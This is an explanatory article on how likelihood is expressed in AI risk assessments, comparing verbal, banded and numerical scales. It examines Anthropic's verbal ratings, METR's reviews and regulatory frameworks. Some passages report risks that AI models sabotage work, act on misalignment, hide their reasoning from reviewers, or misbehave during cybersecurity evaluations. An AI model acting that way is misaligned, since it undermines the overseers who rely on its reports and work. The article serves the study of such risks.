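# Verbal and Numerical Likelihood Scales in AI Risk Assessment

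## What is a likelihood scale, and what kinds are there?

A likelihood scale is a set of words or numbers for stating how probable or how frequent an event is. Engineers, insurers and nuclear regulators use such scales, and people who assess the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed them. In an AI risk assessment, assessors list the ways an AI system could cause harm, such as by helping a criminal write malware, and rate how likely and how serious each harm is. Developers and regulators can then decide which harms to deal with first, or whether a system is safe enough to release.

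### Scenario, likelihood and severity

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced risk analysis to three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it happens, what are the consequences? An answer to all three is a triplet: a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and a measure of the damage *x*. They defined risk as the whole set of triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

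Risk analysts call the damage term severity, which the *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) defines as the magnitude of the damage or harm. Kaplan and Garrick also added a scenario, number N + 1, to cover everything the analyst has not thought of, and they insisted that it needs a likelihood like any other. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used the triplet ever since, according to *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (2016), by Commission staff Siu, Stutzke and colleagues.

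The vocabulary is less settled than the formula. *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) recalls that the Society for Risk Analysis set up a committee soon after its founding to define "risk", which gave up after four years and told authors to define the word themselves. "Likelihood" also lacks an agreed definition. Aven and colleagues treat it as a synonym for probability. The risk-management standard ISO 31000 uses it more broadly to mean the chance of something happening, whether described in general terms or mathematically, as a probability or as a frequency over a given period (wording reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Likelihood* entry). Under the ISO definition, either words or numbers can express the likelihood in the triplet.

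### One scenario on four scales

Take an invented scenario. A criminal group uses an AI model to write malware, and the malware shuts down a regional hospital network for more than a day. Four assessors with the same view of the matter could write:

- "unlikely";
- between 1% and 10% over the next five years;
- 4.9% over the next five years;
- 0.01 events per year.

"Unlikely" comes from a verbal scale, an ordered list of words with no numbers attached. The standard ISO 22399, as quoted by the online encyclopedia BCMpedia, offers two such lists: "rare, unlikely, moderate, likely, almost certain" and "incredible, improbable, remote, occasional, probable, frequent". "Unlikely" is second-lowest on the first list but missing from the second, where the same assessor would have to pick another word, perhaps "remote". A word's meaning therefore depends partly on the other words in its list. The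 word alone also leaves out the time period, so a reader can't tell whether the hospital shutdown is unlikely this year or unlikely ever.

A banded scale, also called a semi-quantitative scale, divides likelihood into categories with numerical limits, such as 1% to 10%. The bands are often a factor of ten wide, so the neighbours of this one would run from 0.1% to 1% and from 10% to 100%. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes an existing method for AI risks whose bands span orders of magnitude in this way. An assessor who picks a band says only that the likelihood falls within its limits. If new evidence doubled the estimate for the hospital scenario from 4.9% to 9.8%, the band would stay the same.

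A probability over a period, such as 4.9% over five years, is the chance that the event happens at least once in that time. An assessor can give so exact a number even to an event that has never happened. Kaplan and Garrick explain this with a basket of 1,000 numbered lottery coupons, well mixed. A probability of 0.049 is how confident a blindfolded person would be of drawing number 49 or lower, and an assessor can be equally confident about an event involving a hospital network. Aven and colleagues define the probability as the price at which the assessor would be equally content to buy or sell a ticket that pays one unit of money if the event occurs.

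A frequency is the expected number of events per unit of time or use. Siu and colleagues warn that it does not predict when events will happen. If a nuclear plant loses its outside power supply 0.05 times a year, the losses average twenty years apart but need not come at regular intervals. For the hospital scenario, 0.01 a year means an average gap of a century, but the shutdown could still come next month. If the rate is steady, the chance of at least one shutdown over five years is 4.9%.

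The two numbers are close only because the event is rare. Suppose instead that criminals used AI to send convincing fraudulent emails to the same hospitals 40 times a year. The frequency would be 40 per year, and the probability of at least one such email over five years would be practically 100%. That probability would also be practically 100% if the frequency were only 4 per year. The frequency still distinguishes the two cases because it can exceed one, whereas a probability can't exceed 100%. Some events, such as Kaplan's example of a mission to Mars, can happen only once. He recommends using a probability for these "one shot" situations and a frequency for repetitive ones.

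### Which arithmetic each scale allows

The type of scale determines whether an assessor may add, average or multiply likelihoods. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) sorts scales by which changes to the numbers leave the scale as useful as before.

On an ordinal scale, any change that preserves the order will do. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals. One may say that one mineral is harder than another, and one may find the median of a group, but the numbers carry no information about distance. A ratio scale, such as length, is much stricter: one may only multiply every value by a constant, as in going from feet to inches. In return it has a true zero, and sums, averages and statements like "twice as long" all make sense. Between the two Stevens put interval scales, such as Celsius temperature, where differences have meaning but ratios do not, because the zero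 is a convention. (He also had a fourth type, the nominal scale, for numbers that serve only as names, like those on football shirts.)

Verbal likelihood scales are ordinal, meaning that their words have an order but no set distances between them. Organisations often number the words, say from 1 for "rare" to 5 for "almost certain", and then average the numbers. The ranking of scenarios can then depend on the numbers chosen. If three assessors rate scenario A as 2, 2 and 5, and scenario B as 3, 3 and 4, the averages are 3.0 and 3.3, so B looks likelier. Numbering the top word 10 instead of 5 keeps the words in the same order, but it raises A's average to 4.7 while B's stays at 3.3, so A looks likelier. The medians, 2 for A and 3 for B, are the same under both numberings.

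Frequencies are on a ratio scale. Zero means no events, 0.02 a year is twice 0.01, and two separate scenarios at 0.01 and 0.03 a year add up to 0.04. Probabilities also have a true zero and meaningful ratios, but the ceiling at 100% complicates addition. Two independent scenarios at 60% each give an 84% chance that at least one occurs, not 120%. Doubling the period also slightly less than doubles the probability. At 0.01 events a year, the probability of at least one event is 4.9% over five years and 9.5% over ten.

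Banded scales combine features of ordinal and numerical scales. On their own, the band numbers (1 to 5, for example) give only an order, but the limits of each band are probabilities that one can calculate with. If two independent scenarios are both in the 1–10% band, the chance that at least one occurs is between about 2% and 19%, a range that spans two bands. Where every band is a factor of ten wide, the assessor at least knows the size of each step, which words alone do not provide.

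*Statistics and the Theory of Measurement* (Hand, 1996) traces a long dispute over Stevens's rules. Critics replied that statistical methods make assumptions about distributions, not types of scale, and that one can calculate with numbers wherever they came from. Hand thinks the two sides often want different things. Some want numbers that reflect real relations between objects, and others want numbers that predict well. Someone who cares only about prediction could defend averaging 1-to-5 scores if the averages predicted incidents. Stevens himself conceded that "illegal" averages often lead to fruitful results, but he argued that they go wrong to the extent that the steps of the scale are unequal. A verbal scale does not show how unequal its steps are.

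### Expected harm and the risk matrix

Multiplication is the most important operation in practice because it combines likelihood with severity. If both are true quantities, their product is the expected harm. TU Delft's engineering textbook *Definition of Risk* writes this for a single scenario as E(d) = p · d, which is in euros per year if the probability is per year and the damage is in euros. If the hospital shutdown would cost €50 million and happens 0.01 times a year, the expected harm is €500,000 a year. The likelihood may itself be a product. Murray and colleagues multiply the frequency of the triggering event by the probability that the whole chain of events then follows, and then by the harm. Two attacks a year, each with a 0.5% chance of shutting the network down, would give the same 0.01 shutdowns a year.

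Kaplan and Garrick disliked defining risk as this product. They preferred to say that risk is "probability and consequence", because multiplying the two can give a rare disaster the same value as a frequent nuisance. Ten small outages a year at €50,000 each also come to €500,000, but a hospital would prepare for them quite differently. Siu and colleagues accept the objection but note that a single number is easy to compare with a numerical safety goal. Aven and colleagues would keep expected values for large populations and for the risk to an individual, where they consider such values informative.

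Assessors who have only categories cannot compute expected harm, and many use a risk matrix instead. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, describes it as a table that maps ratings of frequency and severity to levels of priority. A small invented one:

| Likelihood | Minor harm | Serious harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely | Low | Medium | High |
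| Rare | Low | Low | Medium |

An assessor who rates a hospital shutdown "unlikely" and "serious" looks up that pair in a table and gets "medium". Whoever drew up the table decided in advance how to weigh likelihood against severity, so the assessor doesn't multiply the two. Cox shows that such tables can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

### Uncertainty about the number, and the record behind it

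An assessor who writes "0.01 events per year" may be sure of that figure or may be guessing. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, unlike aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance variation. Siu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a pump. The number of times it will fail in a series of trials depends on chance, but its underlying failure rate is a fixed quantity, and more trials would reduce uncertainty about it. They add that where to draw the line between the two kinds of uncertainty is a modelling decision. In the hospital case, an assessor could know that the rate is 0.01 and still not know whether the shutdown will happen this year. More realistically, she does not know whether the rate is nearer 0.001 or 0.1.

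Kaplan's remedy is to state a probability *of* a frequency, which means spreading one's confidence over the possible rates. Suppose the assessor puts 5% of her confidence below 0.001 a year and 5% above 0.1, with the rest in a lognormal curve (a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten) between them. Her median is then 0.01, but her mean is about 0.027 because the high rates pull the average up. Both are reasonable summaries of the same belief, yet the median falls within a limit of 0.02 a year and the mean exceeds it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance for reactors uses the mean.

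Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, call an assessor calibrated if, in the long run, the proportion of true statements among those given a certain probability equals that probability. For example, 80% of the statements given a probability of 80% should be true. The assessor is overconfident if only 70% of them are true, and underconfident if 95% are. One measure of calibration described in the paper is the squared difference between the stated probability and the proportion true, averaged over all the statements. For 100 statements given 80%, of which 70 are true, the score is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01, where zero means perfect calibration.

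A single outcome proves little about whether an estimate was good, since an event given 70% should fail to happen three times in ten. An assessor can also be well calibrated without being informative. If 5% of the listed scenarios eventually occur, an assessor who gave every one of them 5% is perfectly calibrated but hasn't helped anyone decide which to worry about. That assessor lacks what Lichtenstein and colleagues call resolution, the ability to sort events into groups that differ in how often they happen.

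### What an assessment needs from a scale

Most assessments have more than one author and many readers, so people who hold the same belief should choose the same value, and readers should be able to tell from that value what the person believed. Kaplan joked that the world's problems all come from people using the same words with different meanings or different words with the same meaning. A shared scale cannot remove disagreement about the facts. Kaplan and Garrick mention a man in Los Angeles who did not know there was a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have called reaching in safe, while anyone who knew about the snake would have called it very risky, whatever scale they used.

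An assessment also has to separate large risks from small ones. AI harms range from fraud that happens every day to catastrophes that have never happened, and the scale must cover both. If the top category is "above 10% over five years", a harm with a 12% probability gets the same rating as one with a 95% probability. Putting such different risks in one category is called range compression. Adding categories reduces it if assessors can tell the categories apart.

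Some decisions depend on whether a risk exceeds a limit, or risk threshold. Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours, or once in 114,155 aircraft-years. To check a risk against a limit, the assessor needs both in the same unit. A band is precise enough only if the limit does not fall between its endpoints. With a band of "1–10% over five years", the assessor can tell whether the risk is within a 10% limit but not whether it is within a 5% limit.

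Finally, later evidence should be able to correct the assessment. Kaplan and Garrick used Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, and counted the absence of an event as evidence. Five years without a hospital shutdown would make a rate of 0.1 a year somewhat less credible but would hardly affect the credibility of 0.01. Correction is therefore slow for rare harms, even when the estimate is numerically precise. It can be quick when the assessment predicts a large change. Murray and colleagues imagine a risk model that predicts a tenfold rise in damages. If the yearly figures then show no change, analysts know that the model needs a review, whereas a forecast that damages will rise "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong.

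## Which likelihood scales do AI developers and regulators use?

Most published assessments of advanced AI express likelihood in words, if at all. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, grades its catastrophic risks with terms like "very low". OpenAI and Google DeepMind base safeguards mainly on what a model can do, so they can act without estimating how likely harm is. The European Union asks developers for a probability but lets them answer in words.

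### Anthropic's "very low" and "low"

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the "sabotage risk" from Claude Opus 4 as "very low, but not fully negligible". This is the risk that the model would, without being told to, take actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They called the document a risk report because they were not arguing that the risk had met a level fixed in advance, as the term "safety case" might imply. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a co-author adds that safety cases in related fields tend to rest on decades of frequency statistics, which AI developers don't have.

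Anthropic has since published more ratings, all in words:

| Published | Risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Sabotage, mainly by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Automated research and development | Very low |
| February 2026 | Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
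| February 2026 | Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, but with substantial uncertainty |
| April 2026 | Misalignment of Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low |

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains the four February ratings that cover the company's models as a whole, but its summary gives no numerical range for any of them. Anthropic rates three of the risks as some version of "very low" and one as "low", then concludes that all four are "low". "Low" therefore means both one step on the scale and the whole bottom end of it. The phrase "but not negligible" is just as hard to place on the scale. It appears in the rating for sabotage but not in the one for automated research, which could mean that Anthropic thinks the automated research risk is smaller, or only that different people drafted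 the two entries.

The February report describes conditions under which a likelihood term would apply. Anthropic would consider serious sabotage "very unlikely" if models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people closely reviewed all their work. It would consider serious sabotage "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. These examples show which facts would change the rating, but they don't help readers compare sabotage with a risk from outside AI, since "highly plausible" could mean 20% or 80%.

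In a footnote, Anthropic says it prioritises forms of sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least 50% relative to its previous level. It gives no baseline. A 50% increase would add half a percentage point to a 1% chance of catastrophe, but five points to a 10% chance. The figure measures the severity of successful sabotage, while Anthropic describes the likelihood of the sabotage itself only in words.

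Small changes to those words are easy to miss. In February, a separate Anthropic sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 rated the risk "very low but not negligible". Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) described the same risk as "low, but not negligible". A journalist would be unlikely to change 0.1% to 1% without noticing, but dropping "very" looks like ordinary editing. Six months later, Anthropic itself raised a rating from "very low" to "low", and the change made headlines.

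Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, came in between. It rated the risk "very low" but higher than for Anthropic's earlier models. Anthropic added the comparison because the "very low" category was too wide to show an increase it considered worth reporting, which is an example of range compression. Readers can tell from the comparison that the risk rose, but not whether it rose by a tenth or tenfold.

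### Why the rating changed in August 2026

The latest report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August, covers the period up to 15 July 2026 and rates the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", which is higher than before. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic attributed the increase to recent disclosures that models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. But it also wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", and that it had raised the rating to reflect uncertainty. Anthropic had Claude review the draft and then published the review, in which Claude described the change as "genuinely contested inside the company".

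Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) simplified this, reporting that risks were still low but not as low as before. A reader who saw only the rating would conclude the same. But a change from "very low" to "low" could mean either that the assessor now thinks harm is more likely, or that the assessor thinks the old estimate was about right but trusts it less.

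Raising a rating because of uncertainty can still make sense. The August report treats risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that safeguards fail to prevent, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Greater uncertainty can raise an expected value even when the central estimate stays the same. The assessor of the hospital shutdown, for example, had a median of 0.01 a year and a mean of about 0.027. If an unexpected incident leads her to widen her range of rates about threefold in each direction, her median remains 0.01, but her mean, the expected number of shutdowns a year, roughly triples to about 0.085. She could report both numbers, whereas Anthropic had to choose one word. In February, Anthropic had reported the rating and the uncertainty separately for novel weapons, giving a rating of "low" and noting "substantial uncertainty" alongside it.

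The definitions that thezvi goes through from the August report include "misalignment", "pervasive", "known" and "severe", but not "low" or "very low". The 15 July date determines which models and events the report covers, but not how long those models have to cause harm. The ratings could therefore refer to a catastrophe within a year or to one that a present-day model helps cause a decade later.

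The missing definitions matter more in August than before because the argument now has the form of a calculation. As thezvi explains, Anthropic splits the risk into parts and factors each part into three terms: the probability that a given kind of misalignment exists, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that goes unmitigated. The three terms could be multiplied if they were numbers, but Anthropic instead argues for claims such as "unlikely", "somewhat likely" and "low", and then judges the overall risk from them.

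One of these claims is that severe misalignment across many situations, of a kind Anthropic doesn't know about, is "very unlikely". In four supporting claims, each based on different evidence, Anthropic rates it "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "unlikely". Four moderate reassurances can add up to a strong one only if they are fairly independent. If each piece of evidence independently halved the odds, the four would cut them to a sixteenth, but if all four depended on the same assumption, they might do little more than halve them. The overlap seems considerable, since thezvi reports that Anthropic admits many of its claims would fail if models turned out to be good at acting covertly.

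Verbal ratings still allow some consistency checks. One claim rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". Thezvi points out that the total risk must then be at least "low", since a sum of harms can't be smaller than one of its parts. On that reading, the overall rating could not have been "very low", and the caution about recent incidents made no difference to it.

Anthropic also revised its February assessment of chemical and biological weapons risk after discovering that contractors had been using models without the usual filters. The Next Web reports that Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed in February as "low", up from the "very low" it originally published. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but readers can't tell how large the error was. The risk might have been only slightly higher than Anthropic had thought, enough to cross the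 unstated boundary between the two ratings, or it might have been ten times higher.

### How METR has judged the ratings

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the October 2025 report before publication and agreed with its rating. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR describes catastrophic sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the conclusions, without attaching a number to either term. The difference probably seemed unimportant at the time, but Anthropic treated the two terms as separate ratings in August 2026, so it is now unclear which one METR endorsed.

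METR also quotes Anthropic's explanation that "very low but not negligible" means the models "do not pose a significant risk" of the actions in question, but "significant" is also undefined.

METR graded its objections as minor, significant or critical, depending on whether they were likely to change the report's main conclusion. Its chief disagreement was that Opus 4 could be doing a good deal of misaligned reasoning "instinctively", without writing it down. METR considered this unlikely, and although the possibility slightly reduced its confidence in the conclusion, the rating stayed the same. On a numerical scale, the same doubt could have moved the estimate from, say, 0.5% to 0.7%. METR did not ask for a measurable quantity in the risk rating, though it did elsewhere in the review. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning on "complex" tasks, and METR suggested restating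 this in terms of how long a task the model could complete without being found out.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk from automated research and development was "very low", and did not think Anthropic's Risk Report adequately supported it. An updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), reached the same conclusion. METR could object to the argument without offering its own figure, and the rating could still have been right.

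The two reviews of the August report agree that the risk is "low", but with very different levels of confidence. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They seem to hold a low central estimate with a long upper tail, which "we agree that it is low" doesn't convey.

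METR had much more access when it reviewed the section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because the threshold concerns what the models can do, while "low" refers to the harm expected from them.

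Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this sort of review faces a more general obstacle, because companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify, and it is hard to bound the risk with confidence even a few months ahead. The difficulty of bounding the risk limits how much numbers could help outsiders verify claims. If a developer replaced "low" with "below 1% before July 2027", reviewers would have a definite claim to examine, but a year without incident would be almost no evidence that the figure was right.

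### Thresholds that leave likelihood out

Many company policies use capability thresholds, which do not require estimating how many criminals will try to use a model or how often they will succeed. The developer tests whether the model can do something dangerous. If it can, certain safeguards must be in place before it is developed further or released.

In the hospital example, the yearly number of shutdowns depends on how often groups attack, how much the model helps them, and how well the hospitals defend themselves. Only the second is a property of the model, and the developer can measure it in advance, for instance by having testers use the model to attack a simulated network. The other two depend on people whom the developer doesn't control and may know little about. A capability threshold is based only on how much the model helps, so the developer doesn't have to guess the other two.

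The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability. A model at the "High" level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model at the "Critical" level could open up new ones. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It gives no comparable figure for likelihood, but requires that a risk be "plausible" for OpenAI to track an area and that safeguards later "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

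The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* comes closer to including likelihood. It sets "critical capability levels" at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. A model reaches the first level for cyberattacks if it helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Applying that definition literally requires estimates of both likelihood and severity. The framework does not specify how much expected harm is too much, or over what period. In practice, the company can test how much a model improves an attacker's abilities, but it must judge how much expected harm would result and whether that is too much.

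Capability thresholds that leave out likelihood can miss large differences in risk. If two developers have equally capable models, and one offers its model to 100 vetted security firms while the other offers it to 100 million anonymous users, both models fall on the same side of any capability threshold, though the second will probably contribute to far more attacks. A company that sets its threshold at "helps a novice write working malware" rather than "finds new vulnerabilities unaided" has still judged which ability makes serious harm too likely, but it hasn't expressed that judgement as a likelihood.

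Changes to a threshold are hard to assess when the developer hasn't stated the risk it was meant to prevent. Anthropic's trigger for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people who might build them. The Next Web reports that it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may provide significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Because the old threshold came without a statement of risk, outsiders can only compare the wording of the two, not whether they prevent the same risk. Thezvi no longer takes such thresholds literally. He expects companies to amend them when a model crosses one in a way that seems harmless, and to act anyway when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold.

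### Limits on the risk itself

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes stating openly how much risk is acceptable, using risk thresholds like those of aviation and nuclear regulators. In its example, the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. This threshold limits the increase due to AI, so it does not hold the developer responsible for attacks that would have happened anyway.

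"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" argues that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, because people ultimately care about harm, and capabilities matter only so far as they lead to it. But it does not recommend relying on risk thresholds alone, since nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably enough to check whether a system is within the limit. It recommends that companies define risk thresholds first, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then base most decisions on the capability thresholds.

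An invented example of these steps starts from the earlier figure of 0.01 hospital shutdowns a year, based on two attacks a year with a 0.5% chance of success each. A regulator decides that AI may add at most another 0.01. If the number of attacks stays at two, the chance of success may rise to 1% per attack. The developer then looks for the test result at which a model would give attackers that much help and makes it the capability threshold, so that staff only need to run the test from then on.

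The weak point is the assumed number of attacks. If AI makes attacks so cheap that there are ten a year, each with a 1% chance of success, the expected number of shutdowns is 0.1 a year. The increase of 0.09 is nine times what the regulator allowed, although no model has crossed the capability threshold. Someone therefore has to update the risk estimate as the world changes, even after the developer has a test. That brings back some of the difficulty that capability thresholds were supposed to avoid.

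Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ultimately set risk thresholds, and that the thresholds should arguably guide decisions more directly if risk estimates become more reliable. One argument for setting limits even while estimates are poor is that a company that has to name an acceptable risk beforehand has less room to decide afterwards that whatever risk it finds is acceptable.

Developers have adopted the second half of the proposal much more than the first. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. The commitments let companies define these thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors. In their 2025 frameworks, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both used capabilities and set no numerical limit on the likelihood of harm. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic did judge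 risk directly, but against a different standard, concluding that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test". Verbal ratings such as "very low" are hard to use in such a test because they can't be subtracted from a benefit.

### What regulators ask for

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to things like public health and safety. They can show that they comply by following the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

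For each systemic risk, the Code's chapter on safety and security requires signatories to "estimate the probability and severity of harm". This is a firmer demand than anything in the company frameworks, since a capability test alone does not satisfy it. The Code is much less strict about the form of the answer. Providers may express estimates as a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or in another adequate format, and the estimates may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. The Code gives three examples:

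- a single word for the risk as a whole, such as "moderate" or "critical";
- a verbal matrix entry, such as an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact;
- a numerical matrix entry, with a percentage range for probability and a range in euros for damage.

The first example combines likelihood and severity in one word, so a reader can't recover either. The second separates them, but readers must decide for themselves what "unlikely" means. The third would let the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these providers, compare two companies' estimates directly if both used the same period, but the example doesn't specify one.

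The Code requires signatories to define measurable "risk tiers" for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. These tiers must be defined in terms of what a model can do, though signatories may add estimates of risk or other measures. Koessler and colleagues recommended a similar approach, but they wanted the risk estimate to come first, while the Code makes it optional at this step. A provider could estimate the probability of a cyberattack, as the Code requires, and then use a capability tier to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

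The Code also requires signatories to estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may take into account aggregate forecasts and surveys produced with other providers. Pooling forecasts would help, because one company's guess about its next model is weak evidence about the industry. These forecasts concern when an ability will arrive, so a 70% chance that a model will reach the next cyber tier by the end of 2027 is not a 70% chance of a serious attack. An assessment that puts both kinds of percentage on one page should label them carefully.

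In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) leaves the choice of scale even more open. Its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) covers everything from hiring software to medical systems. It describes risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, and asks organisations to identify and document the likelihood and magnitude of each impact. They may use quantitative, qualitative or mixed methods and draw on past uses of similar systems, public incident reports, outside feedback or other data. NIST's accompanying *Playbook* mentions red-amber-green ratings as one possible scale for impacts, with simulations or econometric methods as alternatives. It advises organisations to apply their scales uniformly across all their AI systems. This makes ratings comparable within a company but not between companies, since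 each may set its own threshold between amber and red.

NIST also does not specify how much risk is tolerable, saying that this depends on the context and the organisation. An assessor can therefore follow the framework with any of the four scales and any limit, or no limit.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, gives numbers for severity but not for likelihood. It counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The only likelihood requirement is that the risk be "foreseeable and material". Large developers must publish the thresholds they use to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose such a risk, but they can decide for themselves how likely the harm would have to be.

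## Do assessors mean the same thing by "unlikely"?

In March 1951, a US National Intelligence Estimate warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had had in mind when they agreed to the wording. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

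In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent wrote that the misunderstanding with readers perhaps troubled him less than the one among the board's members, who had worked on the text together and believed they agreed. They had been issuing estimates for months and might never have discovered that they disagreed without that chance conversation.

Kent's remedy was a table matching words to odds. His first version gave odds for eleven phrases, but the intelligence did not justify such fine distinctions, and readers would have missed them anyway. He started again from the numbers and settled on five grades, from "almost certain" (93%, give or take 6 points) down to "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5). "Unlikely" shared a grade with "probably not" at about 30%, although Kent also told readers that "unlikely" meant roughly one chance in four. Some colleagues liked the table and others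 laughed at it. He eventually gave up on an agreed vocabulary.

"Unlikely" was among the expressions that US intelligence and policy staff interpreted more consistently in a 1964 survey. For *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* (1964), David Wark sent a questionnaire to intelligence and policy offices, and 240 analysts and 63 policy officers replied. They matched 41 expressions to percentages in steps of ten. The most common answer for "unlikely" was 20%, and about 80% of each group answered within ten points of that. For "serious possibility", only 49% of the analysts answered within ten points of the most common answer.

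However, two features of the questionnaire make agreement on "unlikely" look stronger than it is. Answers within ten points of 20% count as agreement, so two people can "agree" when one answers 10% and the other 30%, a threefold difference. The form also had no options between 0 and 10%, so an analyst who took the word to mean 3% had to round.

### How far readings spread

Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, combined 20 studies that had asked people to put numbers on 52 expressions of probability. The participants were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, but not for "possible", the average barely depended on who answered or how the researchers asked the question. Mosteller and Youtz concluded that an official code matching words to numbers might work.

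Individuals can disagree even when the average is stable across studies. Spedden and Ryan (1992), in *Probabilistic Connotations of Carcinogen Hazard Classifications*, told 76 health-management students that scientists had classified a chemical as a "possible" human carcinogen, and asked them to rate it from 0 to 100%. The mean was 43%, close to the averages in earlier studies, but only three students gave an answer between 31% and 49%. Eleven students rated a "probable" carcinogen no higher than a "possible" one.

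Mosteller and Youtz's averages are useful to someone who writes for thousands of readers and wants to know how the typical reader will interpret a phrase. An AI risk assessment may have five authors, who need to know how much any two of them are likely to differ. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) measured such differences among 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian. Each participant read eight sentences from US intelligence reports, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and gave a lowest, best and highest estimate of the probability the report's authors had meant.

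The average best estimate for "unlikely" was 29%. When the researchers later asked about the word without a sentence around it, the average was 22%. The standard deviation of the best estimates was 20.7 points for "unlikely", against 13.0 for "likely". For "unlikely", that implies a root-mean-square gap of about 29 points between two randomly chosen participants, as large as the average best estimate. Some of this spread may come from people who misread the question and gave the chance that the event would *not* happen, but the study doesn't show how many did.

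Wintle and colleagues also compared each participant's range with the official US range for the word. They scored the match by dividing the overlap between the two ranges by the total span of both. Someone who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, when the official range is 5–20%, scores 10/19, or 53%. Participants who saw only the words averaged 32%, and those who saw the official range in brackets after the word averaged 66%. Budescu and colleagues had also found this improvement with climate reports. A link to a table of ranges raised the average only to 39%, and fewer than half of the participants who had the link clicked on it.

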